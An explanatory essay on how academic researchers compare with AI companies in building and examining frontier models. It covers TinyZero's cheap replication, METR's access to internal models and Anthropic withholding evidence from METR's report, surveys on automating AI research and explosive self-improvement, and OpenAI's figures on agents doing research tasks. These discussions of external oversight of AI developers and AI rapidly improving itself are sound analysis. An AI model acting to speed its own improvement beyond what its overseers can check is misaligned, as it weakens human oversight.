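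Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and several colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a small model four days after DeepSeek released R1. Their project, TinyZero, used the numbers game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 8 can reach 23 with 3 × 5 + 8. A program can check any answer instantly, so the researchers did not need people to grade the model's work. A model with three billion parameters learned to try combinations, notice mistakes and start again. The researchers said the computing cost less than $30.

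TinyZero confirmed that the published idea worked, but it did not reproduce DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters and can solve many kinds of problem. Its $30 cost excludes the researchers' time and the cost of the starting model, which Alibaba had trained and released. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's starting model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

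As Houssard notes, some academic teams can replicate companies' advances with limited resources. TinyZero suggests that this is likely to work when the company has published the method, a suitable open model exists, and the effect appears at a small scale. The effect did not appear in the smallest model that Pan's group tried, which had half a billion parameters. The group could not have reproduced an effect that needs a model a thousand times larger, even with a perfect description of the method.

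### What people take with them when they leave

Staff who change employers take their tacit knowledge with them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Three doubted that companies could protect a lead through secrecy, because employees move, spies steal information and rivals make the same discoveries independently.

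Most of the know-how that leaves an AI company probably goes to other companies. When Yao Shunyu left Anthropic, he went to Google, which could use what he knew straight away. Someone with the same experience who joins a university can teach it to students, but may have too few chips to apply much of it. Confidentiality agreements also limit what former employees can share, and their knowledge goes out of date as their old colleagues develop new methods.

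Open weights and technical reports are more useful to universities than staff moves. But universities get them only when a company decides to publish, and a company can stop publishing.

### Who can examine a frontier model

Concentrating the know-how in a few companies could make AI safer in some ways, because governments would have fewer developers to supervise and dangerous methods would spread more slowly. But few independent people can check the companies' claims, and how much they can check depends on their access.

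| Access | What an examiner can do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Use over the internet | Test how a model responds | Almost anyone |
| Open weights | Study a model's inner workings and retrain it | Anyone with enough chips |
| Inside access | Test unreleased models, see internal data and interview staff | The company and people it invites |

Most academics have only the first two, and the second does not apply to closed models. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. This should help their research and let more of them test the models' behaviour, but using ChatGPT does not reveal how OpenAI trained it. Published test results are hard to check for the same reason. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies tend to report results but give too little detail about their methods and whether the test questions appeared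 in the training data.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, is among the outsiders with the deepest access. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes work with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

METR's reviews show why independent examination matters. An Anthropic report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research was very low. METR (2026) assessed part of the report and would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

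Later in 2026 METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that a public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR wrote about 100 pages, but that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

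That is a serious argument, because publishing a faster way to develop AI could increase the danger METR was investigating. But withholding the full evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, as METR complained. A reasonable compromise would be to show all the evidence to a few other qualified people, including academics, who agree to keep it confidential and report only whether they reached the same conclusion.

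### Academics are more sceptical

Academic and company researchers differ on whether AI will soon take over AI research. In the study by Field and colleagues, people at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, more often saw major obstacles, and were more doubtful that automation would lead to explosive growth, in which each AI system builds a better one faster than the last. Still, only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

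Several participants attributed the difference to culture. Company staff discussed these scenarios at work with their managers' encouragement, while one doctoral student said that an academic who raised them risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers had seen capabilities improve firsthand, and some thought academics were out of touch. But companies also attract people who believe in these scenarios, and they have investors to impress.

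The study is too small to measure opinion among either AI company employees or academics. Field and colleagues did not choose people at random. They invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed included only seven current employees of leading AI companies and nine academics, five of them doctoral students.

The study's summary and main text are also inconsistent about secrecy. According to the summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced research skills for internal use. In the main text, of the 20 participants who answered clearly, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers. Those who expected secrecy cited competitive advantage and the shortage of computing power most often, while those who expected release cited the need for revenue.

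One student interviewed did not think current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but OpenAI has since published AI results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Mathematics may be easier to automate than AI research in one respect, because a computer can check a formal proof, while testing an idea for training a large model often takes a great deal of computing power.

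### When AI does the research, compute may matter more

The value of trained researchers will depend partly on how much of their work AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

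If agents can do research, a laboratory can turn computing power into labour. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At the median rate, a researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days. The federal award for the National AI Research Resource's operations centre averages $7 million a year, which would pay for agents for fewer than 12 researchers at that rate. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but a university has to pay what companies charge.

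OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and separately how much of its staff. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of staff. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that researchers would give up staff a little more readily than compute.

Extra chips also rarely go unused. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that computing for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August, but more work on other models offset about 85% of the reduction. The company expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. Participants in 11 of Field and colleagues' interviews also named it as a possible limit on automated research.

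METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and thought most of the extra speed came from AI itself. These findings do not show that a laboratory could have achieved the same acceleration with little hardware. The AI agents also run on chips, and progress could speed up while Anthropic's training compute kept growing.

### The case for expert judgement

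AI agents may make expert judgement more valuable, because someone has to choose which of many possible experiments to run. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that their work can contain serious mistakes even when it looks finished.

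A simple formula shows how the remaining human work can hold everything up:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents speed up and s is how many times faster they make it. If agents make half the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the project would go twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses similar reasoning to argue that work other than coding limits the gain from faster coding, though some colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

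Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. Employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR found that the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If AI made about half the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the overall speedup would be about 1.9 times. This is only an illustration, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and the 1.9 figure covers a year in which the agents kept improving.

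The formula also assumes that agents never learn to do the other half. The researchers who pre-trained GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, but one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage for long.

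For now, computing power and judgement seem to increase each other's value. A researcher with good judgement can achieve more with a large supply of AI agents, and agents waste less computing power when someone competent directs them. This favours companies that have both. A country with many trained researchers but few chips is worse placed, because its researchers will compete with agents at routine work and have little computing power to test their best ideas.

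Automation could also change how people acquire judgement. Junior researchers usually learn by fixing code, running experiments and asking colleagues for help, and agents are taking over much of that work. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers may be getting better answers more quickly, but they are having fewer of the conversations that spread tacit knowledge. More of that knowledge may end up in agents and records that the company keeps when an employee leaves.

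A university could respond by giving students more practice in choosing problems, designing experiments and finding errors in AI agents' work. Students would need enough computing power to make real choices and see the results. The benefits would also take years to appear, since a student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, three years after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.
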